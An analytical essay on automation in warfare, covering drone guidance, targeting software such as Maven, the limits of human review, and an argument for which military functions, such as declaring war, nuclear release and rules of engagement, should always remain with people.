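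Jamming makes this kind of automation attractive but not necessary. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries both video and commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the pilot off. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

Automatic guidance covers only the end of the attack, after a person has decided what to hit. Kahn describes weapons that can loiter over an area and search for targets by themselves. If such a weapon also attacked without needing approval, the task would be fully automated, and no one would need to know about the particular target before the weapon struck it.

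The pilot's awareness matters most before they mark the target. Once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the drone if a civilian car pulls up, or correct it if the software starts following a different vehicle. The pilot may also not see whether the drone hit anything, so the unit has to send another drone to look or risk attacking a wreck. But jamming would also cut off the video from a drone without automatic guidance, and that drone would probably miss. Automation may therefore add little to the pilot's loss of awareness. This is an inference from how the drones work, because there is little public evidence of what their crews know during these attacks.

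Practitioners do not think that keeping a person in the process removes the danger. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported that one Ukrainian drone developer believed the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### What a shared map lets units see

Ukraine's battle-management software, by contrast, can increase a unit's awareness. Kahn and colleagues describe Delta, GisArta and Kropyva as systems that combine data from battlefield sensors, make it searchable and recommend actions. A company that relied only on its own drones and radio would know little about a tank column behind the next village, but if a neighbouring unit reports the column to a shared system, the company can see it and prepare.

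This improves perception, but comprehension requires more, because a symbol on a map can look current when the report behind it is old. A tank marked 40 minutes ago could be 13 kilometres from its symbol if it has been driving at 20 kilometres an hour. In Minab, an extreme case of the same problem, the report was years out of date.

Sharing a map also means that one false report can mislead every unit using it. Units with separate maps make separate errors, and one may notice that another is wrong. If two units report the same vehicle, it may also be mistaken for two vehicles, or the reports may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

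Russia is introducing a comparable system, Svod. According to Project Ploughshares, it combines reports from drones, other sensors and troops for both commanders and forward units. The group says Russia wanted it partly because its officers had been too slow to make decisions in individual engagements, and warns that such networks also give an enemy more opportunities to insert false data. These are judgements about the design, and it remains uncertain how much Svod improves Russian units' understanding of the battle.

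### Fewer people and less time for each target

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from exercises the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, not from the Iran war. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 cell in Iraq that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Kahn and colleagues say the same work cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the passage CSIS quotes compares staff numbers.

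A smaller staff is cheaper, easier to hide and less exposed to attack. Information also passes between fewer people, so there are fewer chances to lose it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software his colleagues spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Cukor's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much human analysis the smaller cell might lose. If 2,000 people each spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. If software took over all the collecting, a cell of 20 could spend all its time on analysis, but the total would still fall by two-thirds. A cell of 60 would keep all the earlier analysis and still be 97% smaller than the original. These figures are only illustrative, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that particular cell, and the software does some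 analysis itself. On these figures, a force could cut most of the staff without giving up human checks.

Palantir's own claims imply that each target gets very little time. The Rudaw column quotes its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, but took one person two weeks in 2026. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a break, they would have spent about ten minutes on each target. Other people presumably reviewed the work later, but they would also have had 1,000 targets to review.

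Critics fear that such reviews become a formality. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this concern from a hearing in Washington. Klare quotes a newspaper to which Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House made a similar point. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that the software shapes the decision before a person sees it. A reviewer can reject items on a ranked list but may never learn what the software left off. They are also concerned that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support.

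However, faster software does not by itself reduce the time for checking. If it cuts an hour's work to five minutes, staff could spend the other 55 minutes looking for mistakes. Before the attack on Iran, the demand for so many targets on the first day seems to have used up the time that Maven saved. Commanders wanted to hit that many so they could paralyse Iran's forces before they responded. But the loss of checking time was still partly a decision by leaders, who could have used the same software to hit fewer targets with more care.

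### What field reports cannot show

At the same error rate, a force that attacks more targets makes more mistakes. If one target in 500 is wrong, a force that hits 100 targets a day will make a mistake about every five days, and one that hits 1,000 will make two a day. To keep the daily number of mistakes constant, Maven would have to cut the error rate tenfold. But if the faster campaign ended sooner and hit the same total number of targets, it would do no more harm overall.

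Figures from earlier campaigns don't show whether accuracy improved. The newsletter about Palantir repeats figures from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, for American strikes in Somalia. Airwars documented 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years afterwards. Civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, but the United States also loosened its targeting rules and let less senior officers approve strikes over the same period, so the increase could have happened without any AI.

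Near misses seldom become public. *The Data Is the Target*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, mentions one in which the U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led American analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The analysts believed a false output, whereas at Minab people reportedly took the lack of a warning from the system to mean there was no problem. A single example cannot show how often either kind of mistake happens.

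Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Jon Bateman, introducing a Carnegie Endowment interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, complained that the government would not tell the public whether these systems work or how.

The military may already hold better evidence. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A program in which people review targets on screen can record how long each target stayed open, whether the reviewer looked at the latest image and how often reviewers rejected a target. Independent analysts could then re-examine a random sample of approved targets. If they checked 200 of the 1,000 from the first day in Iran and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below about 1.5%, which would still allow up to 15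 wrong targets. If they found ten mistakes in targets that reviewers had approved within seconds, they would have strong evidence that the review had become a formality.

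## The argument that technology cannot determine the conduct of war

Better records could show how carefully people check targets, but not who should decide what the attacks are meant to achieve. The argument of principle is about that decision. Its conclusion is that armed forces should never fully automate certain functions, however good the machines become. It has four steps:

1. War is a contest between opposing wills, and each side fights for political ends.
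2. Both sides revise their ends, and the limits they accept, while they are fighting.
3. A machine pursues the objective that people have given it.
4. People therefore cannot hand over the functions that consist of setting or revising ends.

An end is what a side hopes to get from the war, such as the return of a province. A means is anything the side does to achieve that end, such as shooting down a bomber.

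### A contest of wills

The first two steps go back to Carl von Clausewitz, an early nineteenth-century Prussian general. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), the service's basic manual, borrows his comparison of war to two wrestlers, each using force to throw the other. Because the enemy has plans of its own, every move changes the problem. The manual's most important principle is that war must serve policy. It adds that governments may have to adjust their aims to the means they have, and that fighting can change the political situation in unintended ways.

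*Technology* (Dunlap, 1999), an essay on the ethics of new weapons, describes a case from the 1991 Gulf War. American guided weapons destroyed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad. The planners knew it was a command post, but not that the families of senior Iraqi officials were sheltering there. Television then showed rescuers pulling bodies from the wreckage. Although the weapons had hit their target, American leaders feared the public's reaction and almost entirely stopped bombing the capital.

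The U.S. Marine Corps concludes that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation", because it takes awareness of the situation and the creativity to find a practical solution. It also states that technology "cannot and should not attempt to eliminate humanity from the process of waging war", but it argues mainly for "cannot". Part of that argument is true by definition. If war is defined as a clash of human wills, two governments that fought entirely with machines would still be waging a human war. The definition therefore doesn't settle how much of the work people must do themselves.

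### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) give a more exact account of what people contribute. They distinguish prediction (filling in missing information from available data) from judgment (deciding how much each possible outcome matters). They argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

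An air-defence example shows the difference. Suppose software estimates that an incoming object is a missile with probability p, and that otherwise it is an airliner. Let M be the harm if the battery holds fire and the object is a missile, and A the harm if it fires and the object is an airliner. Firing does less harm on average when:

pM > (1 − p)A, which is the same as p > A/(A + M)

If the two harms are equal, the battery should fire when p is above 50%. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as the other harm, it should fire only when p is above about 91%. If p is 80%, it should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. If the two governments then begin ceasefire talks that a wrong shot could wreck, A rises, and the right action may change even though the radar picture has not. Software can apply the formula, but it needs values for A and M, which depend on what the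 war is for.

According to Goldfarb and Lindsay, machines can take over a decision when people can state their judgment in advance. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. They sort military work by how clear the judgment is and how much relevant data exists:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
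|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do better, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Only the difficulty of judgment is relevant to the argument that technology cannot, in principle, determine the conduct of war. A weapon that picks the wrong target because it has too little data may do better with more. Goldfarb and Lindsay regard setting objectives and rules of engagement, which limit when forces may fire, as the highest act of judgment because it depends on political preferences and moral values.

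Machine prediction and human judgment are hard to separate in practice, and an article from CSIS argues that the line between them will become increasingly blurred. For instance, engineers who label certain movements "hostile" in a system's training examples are making a judgment that the officer who later reads the system's estimate may not know about.

The same difficulty affects a popular proposal for dividing work between people and machines. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) use the OODA loop, a model by the U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. They expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but want a person to keep the decision because it still needs professional experience and judgment. However, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military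 Decision-Making Process*, Boyd considered orientation, the step that gives information its meaning, the central one. The article adds that Clausewitz's mark of military genius, the quick recognition of a hidden truth, also belongs to orientation. A commander who chooses between three options after software has interpreted the battle still makes the decision, but may exercise much less judgment.

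### Three meanings of "cannot"

"Technology cannot determine the conduct of war" can mean that technology does not settle who wins, that machines lack judgment, or that they lack authority, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

There is good evidence that technology alone does not decide who wins, because enemies respond to new weapons. Dunlap describes how, when Iraq set fire to oil fields in Kuwait, the smoke made guided weapons and satellites less effective. An Iraqi armoured force came out of the smoke to attack U.S. Marines. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that a machine gun would be invaluable against an ancient army with spears, but that such armies seldom exist in a world that can make machine guns. The Marine Corps manual calls any technological advantage temporary, though it also says that whoever first exploits a new development gains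 significantly.

The argument that technology cannot determine the conduct of war does not show that any military function should stay with people. Rifles do not determine who wins either, and nobody concludes that armies should do without them. The argument is compatible with full automation, because a government could automate its whole army and still lose to a cleverer opponent.

If machines lack judgment, forces have a reason to keep some functions with people while that remains true. To show that people must always keep those functions, the claim would have to hold for every possible machine. Clausewitz, whom Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) quote at the start of *Prediction and Judgment*, came close to claiming this. He thought no model of the art of war could support a commander at all times, because talent works outside the rules. However, he was thinking of written rules, and much modern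 software learns from examples instead. *Prediction and Judgment* bases its own case on scarcity, since good data and clear judgment may both be missing in war. That reason is more durable than a complaint about particular software, but it still depends on circumstances that can change.

Of the three meanings, only the claim that machines lack authority supports "never", because it does not depend on how well they perform. A retired general may have better judgment than the defence minister, but he cannot order troops across a border, because he holds no office and does not answer to parliament. He would not gain that power by becoming wiser. If a machine's position is the same, improving it will not entitle it to choose a country's war aims.

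The argument that technology cannot determine the conduct of war needs more support than its defenders sometimes give it. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders can delegate the execution of a task but not responsibility for it. His example is a U.S. Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another. The Navy holds her responsible even though someone else is steering. But the example also shows that a person can delegate a great deal and remain responsible. If commanders remain responsible even for decisions they hand to machines, then responsibility alone is not a reason to forbid handing them over.

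The argument is missing the premise that some choices are wrong to hand over even if one accepts the blame for them. The captain may let another officer steer, but not decide which country to attack. Filler makes a similar distinction when he writes that tools provide means while people must provide purpose. In his view, a commander who treats an algorithm's recommendation as binding has surrendered responsibility.

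A legislature might still pass a law that gave a machine authority over war aims. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* offers a reason to object. People need protection from arbitrary government, so courts must be able to correct those who use force, and a court can convict a commander but not a robot. The claim that technology can never determine the conduct of war is then only as strong as this principle about legitimate government. The argument also does not explain why a dictator whom no court can convict, and who is therefore not accountable either, would choose the ends of a war more legitimately than a machine.

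### Mission command when machines carry out the orders

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Marine Corps gives the example of an order to control a bridge so that the enemy cannot escape across the river. Controlling the bridge is the task, and preventing the escape is the intent. If events make the task pointless, the subordinate still follows the intent and acts without waiting for permission.

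The method was partly a response to technology. In the nineteenth century, armies became too spread out and too fast for one person to direct, so Helmuth von Moltke, a Prussian general, gave his commanders broad directives instead of detailed orders. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that newer technology will reverse this, because a general who can watch every platoon on a screen may start directing units instead of guiding their commanders. They contrast a German armoured division that made its own decisions in France in 1940 with the U.S. 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003, whose movements the whole chain of command could follow from a distance. In Afghanistan, they write, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations by squads and platoons.

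Automation could strengthen the tendency to concentrate decisions at the top. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect commanders to have more reason to do this when they can state their judgment in advance, since machines will apply one choice to many situations. When judgment is difficult, they expect junior personnel to make more decisions about what the machines' predictions mean.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* also argues that AI can either centralise or decentralise command. Software on equipment near the front could let small units analyse their own situation when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. The article predicts that the outcome will depend on whether a force already trusts its junior leaders, and reports that the French Army found some centralising digital tools could discourage initiative. Both sides rely on examples and reasoning, and neither measures how often officers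 overrule subordinates. Technology made it possible to micromanage the Marine division in 2003, but Simonetti and Tripodi accept that the division kept its autonomy because its superiors chose to allow it.

A different problem arises when the subordinate is a machine. Suppose a commander orders a group of armed drones to control the bridge, and the enemy begins crossing at a ford upstream. A lieutenant who understood the commander's intent would go to the ford. Drones that pursue only the task would stay at the bridge. The commander would therefore have to foresee the crossing at the ford and write it into the order, which is the detailed control that mission command was meant to avoid.

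Drones that could act on the intent would go to the ford, but they would then have revised their own task. The third step of the argument is therefore too simple, because a machine with a broad objective can set narrower ones for itself, as a lieutenant does. But it has not been given the authority to decide whether stopping the escape still serves the war, for example after the two governments have agreed to let the enemy withdraw.

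Readers can miss this difference because "intent" is used in two senses. Filler describes a framework in which a commander controls a system by authorising it to attack certain kinds of target within set limits. He calls this control through intent, but such limits restrict what the machine may do, whereas intent under mission command allows a subordinate to depart from the plan. A force that replaced its junior leaders with such machines would lose those leaders' initiative even if its generals never interfered.

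### What the argument leaves to machines

Critics can object that the argument excludes very little military work from automation, because most of that work concerns means rather than ends. The argument's own sources partly support this objection. The Marine Corps treats the effects of weapons and the rates of movement and resupply as matters of science, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of many logistical and administrative tasks.

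Defenders of this argument can reply that small actions sometimes change the aims of a war, as the bombing of the Al Firdos bunker changed the limits on a campaign. General Charles Krulak, a former head of the Marine Corps, used the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose local decisions have political consequences. But if the reply means that a person must approve every action that might have such consequences, then a person must approve almost every shot. A more workable requirement is that people set the limits beforehand, learn what happened and can change the limits before the next attack. American leaders did this after Al Firdos, and they could have done it if a machine had chosen the bunker from an approved list.

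Another objection is that radio and radar changed how armies fought, and that earlier changes in speed and distance helped to produce mission command itself. Technology can also influence why governments fight. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, generally defends autonomous weapons, but he considers the most persuasive objection to them to be that democracies will find it easier to go to war if machines reduce casualties. He adds that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. Simonetti and Tripodi likewise worry that leaders who expect little risk to their own troops will find preventive war attractive.

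These effects refute the claim that technology does not affect the ends of war, but not the claim about authority. A fall in house prices influences whether a family moves, but the family still decides. Similarly, a government that goes to war because its drones make war cheap has made a political choice for which voters can hold it responsible. The slogan is false if "determine" means influence, and defensible only if it means decide on the country's behalf.

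### If machine judgment improves

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that AI was little help with political preferences and moral values. Software has since begun to make proposals about both. In the trainee strategists' exercise, for example, the AI system Donovan proposed a national policy. A language model can therefore advise, well or badly, on what a country should try to achieve.

The evidence about means is much stronger. In the U.S. Air Force's September 2025 trial, the best tool produced workable plans far more often than the staff did. But the organisers set the problems, so the trial tested how well software served ends people had already chosen.

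A similar test of ends would be hard to design. Judges can check whether a plan is workable, but people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a province is worth 10,000 lives. A machine could help by predicting the number of deaths or identifying conflicts among a government's aims. It could also learn from past decisions how much leaders have valued such things, but this would not settle how much they should value them now. Human leaders cannot check their choices against correct answers either. They are entitled to choose because of their office, not their record of being right, so the objection that machines may improve does not refute the claim about authority.

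Some replies to this objection are weaker. Filler argues that people who expect machines to be morally better than soldiers mistake consistency for morality, and that machines cannot recognise mercy. The second claim is about what machines can recognise, so a better machine could make it false.

Commanders may also come to defer to a successful machine without anyone granting it authority. Dunlap asked in 1999 what would happen if a computer model showed that one method of attack would kill fewer civilians and the commander chose another. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian casualties, so the commander might have to explain why he had ignored the model. Dunlap left the legal question open, but officers who must justify every departure from the computer's advice, and never have to justify following it, will probably depart from it less often. Simonetti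 and Tripodi describe a related danger, in which leaders treat such a system as an all-seeing oracle and stop consulting experienced staff. The software would then in practice make decisions that the law still assigns to a person.

### Poor human judgment

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are often tired and frightened. The crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data about the airliner but still acted on one another's mistaken reports.

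Heller uses an example from the campaign group Human Rights Watch to test the claim that only people can understand a situation well enough to obey the law of war. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them. He argues that if the guns are recognisably toys, the problem is identifying objects, which machines do well. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to explain the scene, he accepts that a person could understand it better than a machine. But he asks the reader to imagine a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and is terrified of being killed, and who might not understand the scene even though a person could.

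This is a strong objection to the argument that people should stay in control because their judgment is good, but it does not show that machines are better yet. Heller predicted in 2023 that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do.

His defence also depends on people choosing the ends. He answers the objection that a machine should not decide to kill by arguing that autonomous weapons do not decide. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so the people who chose the kinds of target made the decision. If he is right, his position is compatible with the argument of principle. This reply would not apply to a machine that chose its own kinds of target.

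The law of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The advantage of destroying a tank depends on the campaign's goals, so the calculation includes a judgment about ends. Heller accepts that machines will have difficulty assessing proportionality in complicated places such as cities, but sees no reason to think soldiers do it better. He expects machines to have less difficulty where few civilians are present, or where the target is so valuable that only massive civilian harm would be excessive. In those cases, a commander can make the judgment about ends before the attack.

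Keeping people in control of means can also lead to more deaths. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system to feel morally safe has accepted avoidable harm. The argument of principle does not excuse that commander, because both options were ways of pursuing the same end.

### The enemy's speed

A country that reserves decisions for people may face an enemy that lets machines make them. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches that whoever makes and carries out decisions consistently faster gains a tremendous and often decisive advantage. Simonetti and Tripodi quote the Marine general James Cartwright, who predicted in 2007 that future decision cycles would last microseconds. They also discuss "hyperwar", in which machines respond to each other almost instantly and people make hardly any of the decisions. On this view, a country will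 lose the war if its principle of reserving decisions for people slows it down.

The objection is sound for some tasks. If 40 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator must spend ten seconds approving each shot, the operator can approve only 12, and the other 28 missiles go unopposed. But nobody has to reconsider the purpose of the war during those two minutes. A commander can decide before the raid to let the battery fire by itself and review that decision afterwards.

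Filler makes the same point more generally. The telegraph, radio and long-range missiles all shortened the time for decisions and led commanders to delegate authority in advance. He argues that as machines become faster, human responsibility shifts to writing rules of engagement and setting limits beforehand. The Marine Corps emphasizes speed, but it also warns officers not to rush a decision when they have time.

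The reply is weaker when a fast response could itself start or widen a war. In the 1980s, the United States planned the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against ballistic missiles. Supporters justified automating it by the speed of the incoming missiles, and Lindsay recalls that arms-control experts feared it would lead to automatic escalation. A country that automates such responses may gain an advantage, but if its enemy does the same, neither is faster and both have lost the time in which a person might have recognised a false alarm. Simonetti and Tripodi connect this danger with Clausewitz's observation that each side in a war drives the other towards extremes.

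An enemy may accept fewer limits, but *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a country's obligations under the Geneva Conventions do not lapse when its opponent ignores them. This is a reason for a country to keep its principles even if its enemy has none. It does not help a country that would certainly be defeated if it kept them, since a defeated country may lose the power to choose its ends at all. A country would face this problem only if choosing its ends took longer than the enemy allowed. Governments can make this less likely by building forces that can survive a first attack, which gives them time to think before they respond.

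Speed helps only if the machine is solving the right problem. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy who faces good AI to change the problem, for instance by spreading disinformation or dividing an alliance. A country might then win every exchange of missiles and still lose its allies' support for the war.

### How the argument relates to awareness

The empirical claim might no longer hold if machines became so reliable that their crews never had to take over, or if they kept those crews well informed. Neither improvement would affect the argument of principle, because neither would give a machine the authority to decide what the war was for.

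People need to know what is happening in a war to revise their ends well. For example, an automated air-defense battery might work perfectly for a month, while in the last week the enemy stops attacking the capital and sends aircraft only over a disputed island. The change might mean that the enemy would now settle for the island, or that it is preparing a landing there. A commander who sees only the battery's success rate, which has not changed, will miss a possible opening for talks.

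Reliable machines can therefore remove one reason for human awareness, the need to take over after a failure, but people must still judge whether the fighting serves its purpose. A commander might be able to do this while the battery remains fully automated, provided that someone looks for changes in the enemy's behaviour and reports them in time. An officer who tracked each raid by hand might notice such a change without being asked to look, but under full automation someone has to look for it deliberately.

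## Which military functions should stay with people

Armed forces have to decide task by task how much to automate. People may need to take part in a task so that they stay aware of the situation, or because their judgment is better than the machine's. Someone may also need to be responsible for the decision, with the authority to make it and the duty to answer for it, or the law may require a person to be involved.

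Arguments from awareness and judgment usually support keeping a person in a function only for now, because better machines or displays could solve the problem. Legal arguments hold only until a legislature changes the law. Arguments from responsibility can support keeping a person permanently, because a machine does not gain authority by performing well.

| Function | Main reasons for keeping a person | Should forces fully automate it? |
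|---|---|---|
| Starting and ending hostilities | Responsibility, law | Never |
| Nuclear release | Responsibility, judgment | Never |
| Setting the mission and rules of engagement | Responsibility | Never |
| Approving attacks on people | Judgment, law | Not yet |
| Defence against incoming missiles | Awareness | No objection in cleared airspace, not yet in mixed airspace |
| Navigation | Awareness | No objection |
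| Logistics | Awareness | No objection, except for choosing priorities in a shortage |

### Skill, rules, knowledge and expertise

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, explained why some tasks are easier to automate than others. She divided human work into four ascending levels, taking the first three from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill is a practised response to a signal, such as keeping an aircraft in level flight. Rule-following means applying a known procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire. Knowledge means reasoning about a situation that no procedure fits. Expertise is the judgment people develop through long experience and rely on when uncertainty is greatest.

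Machines do best at tasks based on skill or rules, where designers can define success and sensors can quickly measure the result. In air defence, steering a missile takes skill, and assigning launchers from a fixed priority list means following rules. Working out why an airliner has left its corridor takes knowledge, and suspecting that a raid is a diversion may take expertise.

The ladder is a better reason to delay automating a function than to rule it out permanently, because software has moved up the ladder since 2017. For example, the best tool in the U.S. Air Force's September 2025 trial produced workable plans more often than the staff did. The ladder also doesn't measure how much a decision matters, and a task as consequential as turning a key to launch a nuclear missile takes hardly any skill.

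Cummings has also argued that forces should use machines that have proved better than people. This is reasonable, but proof is much easier to get for some tasks than for others. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. To show that a battery mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 40,000 for a missile, its crew would need about 120,000 trials without an error. They could collect these in peacetime by tracking ordinary air traffic with the launchers disconnected and recording what the software would have done. Nobody has a similar supply of realistic trials for deciding whether a man in a crowded street is a fighter.

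### Starting and ending hostilities

A decision to go to war commits a country to killing for a purpose, and only people who hold public office can make it on the country's behalf. National laws usually assign the decision to particular offices. The U.S. Constitution, for instance, gives Congress the power to declare war. A legislature could change such a law, so the stronger reason never to automate the decision is that people must be responsible for it. Software can still estimate how an enemy will respond to an ultimatum, and an automated battery can stop firing at the hour the two governments have agreed on.

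A war can also start without any government deciding to fight. If a country programs its patrol drones to return fire and a nervous gunner on a neighbour's boat shoots at one, the drones could sink the boat before either government hears of the incident. A human crew with permission to defend itself could start the same war. But a lieutenant might hold fire because the shot looked like a mistake, and a lieutenant's error would not recur on every vessel the way a software error could. Governments that want to keep the decision to go to war therefore have to restrict automatic fire in peacetime, especially by machines with nobody on board to protect.

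### Nuclear release

Responsibility is also a reason never to automate nuclear release, because using a nuclear weapon may start a war or change the purpose of one. The need for judgment is another reason to leave the decision to a person, since nobody could test an automated system well enough. Suppose a real nuclear attack came once in 1,000 years and a warning system gave a false alarm once in ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real, so a machine that launched at every alarm would almost always launch by mistake. If false alarms were as rare as attacks, half of its launches would still be mistakes, and engineers would need about 3,000 years without a false alarm to confirm even that rate.

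In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the alert as false. His decision shows that a person can use knowledge the warning system lacks, though one good decision doesn't show that people are reliable.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued the opposite in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), saying that the United States should consider an automated response because newer weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. But a country whose missile submarines can survive a first attack can retaliate later, so the case for automation is much weaker.

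Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These were political statements rather than treaties, and Russia joined none of them.

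American policy became less explicit in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed people from these nuclear decisions. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex on sensitive issues. Congress had adopted a policy in December 2024 that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal that policy.

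A promise that a human will make the final decision gives less protection if software shapes what the president believes. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that human judgment is shrinking in the nuclear domain as well, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. A president with ten minutes to act may be unable to check an AI's assessment that an attack is under way. The American promise of 2022 covered "informing" the decision for this reason, and that part will be the hardest to keep.

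### The mission and the rules of engagement

A mission sets out what a force should achieve, and rules of engagement limit how it may do so. Both depend on what a country wants from the war and how much harm it will accept, so the need for human responsibility is again a reason never to automate these decisions. Software can draft orders or flag conflicting rules, as long as a commander decides which draft to adopt.

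Commanders can lose control of the rules of engagement without noticing, because some of those rules are numbers in software. One example is the threshold score at which a program such as Lavender adds a name to its list. If a contractor's engineers choose that threshold, they in effect write a rule of engagement. To keep control, commanders have to set the threshold themselves, know roughly how many errors it will produce and change it when the political aims change.

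War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* recommends that allied governments agree on which judgments should remain human before they fully integrate AI into targeting. A human decision is hard to restore once a force has cut its staff and built its procedures around the software.

### Attacks on people

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, on fighters who are surrendering and on those too badly wounded to fight. Commanders also have to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people, but no treaty expressly requires someone to approve each target.

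Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that people must make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there are fewer objects to tell apart. But a child crouching on a ruined street might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos does not think a machine that compares pixels with learned patterns can understand such a scene.

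Ramos led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a battle, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. The incident shows how difficult the task is, but it was a human mistake. Ramos thinks software that could point out contradictions might have helped.

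He calls the machine's limits structural, which would support never automating these functions, but his reasons come from how current systems work. If a future machine made fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers in realistic tests, its use of pixels would be a poor reason to reject it. The argument from judgment therefore supports keeping these functions with people for now, but not permanently.

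Some people object on moral grounds to letting machines target and kill people, and the UN secretary-general regards it as a red line. One version of this objection is that nobody should be killed unless a person has considered that death, however accurate the machine is. But an artillery crew firing at a map square doesn't consider each person there either. Those who make this objection need to explain why an autonomous weapon is worse than artillery, or accept that it also applies to much of existing warfare.

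Human approval just before a strike can also come too late to matter. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then appears to have chosen a target there, probably propane tanks. If so, people had already made the most important choice by sending the drone to the station, and having an operator confirm which tank to hit would not have saved anyone. Even if machines eventually become better at identifying individual targets, people should still decide which places and which kinds of people a weapon may attack, because that decision is part of setting the rules of engagement.

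### Incoming missiles

Patriot's mistaken shots show why awareness is the main reason for keeping people in missile defence. But operators cannot approve every shot in a large raid, so there is no good objection to automatic fire against ballistic missiles in airspace that commanders have cleared of friendly aircraft. Where friendly aircraft may be present, a battery should not fire automatically until it has passed a test like the one with 120,000 aircraft. A person should still decide when to switch on automatic mode, and needs to know whether the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft is working.

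Defence against small drones is harder to judge because they fly low over towns and among friendly drones, and are cheap enough to use as decoys. In September 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memorandum speeds up the approval of equipment but does not change the rules for using it. Weighing both risks is fair, since failing to stop a drone can also kill people. To do this well, commanders would need an estimate of how often each system fires at the wrong object.

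### Navigation and logistics

Holding a course mostly takes skill, and choosing a route mostly means following rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it uses AI to navigate. Crews may lose situational awareness while an autopilot steers, so they need to practice taking over, but this risk does not justify steering by hand all the time.

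Navigation can have political consequences. In January 2016, Iran seized two U.S. Navy boats and ten sailors after they strayed into its waters. Software that prevented the boats from crossing the boundary without a commander's permission would probably have protected them better than their human navigators did.

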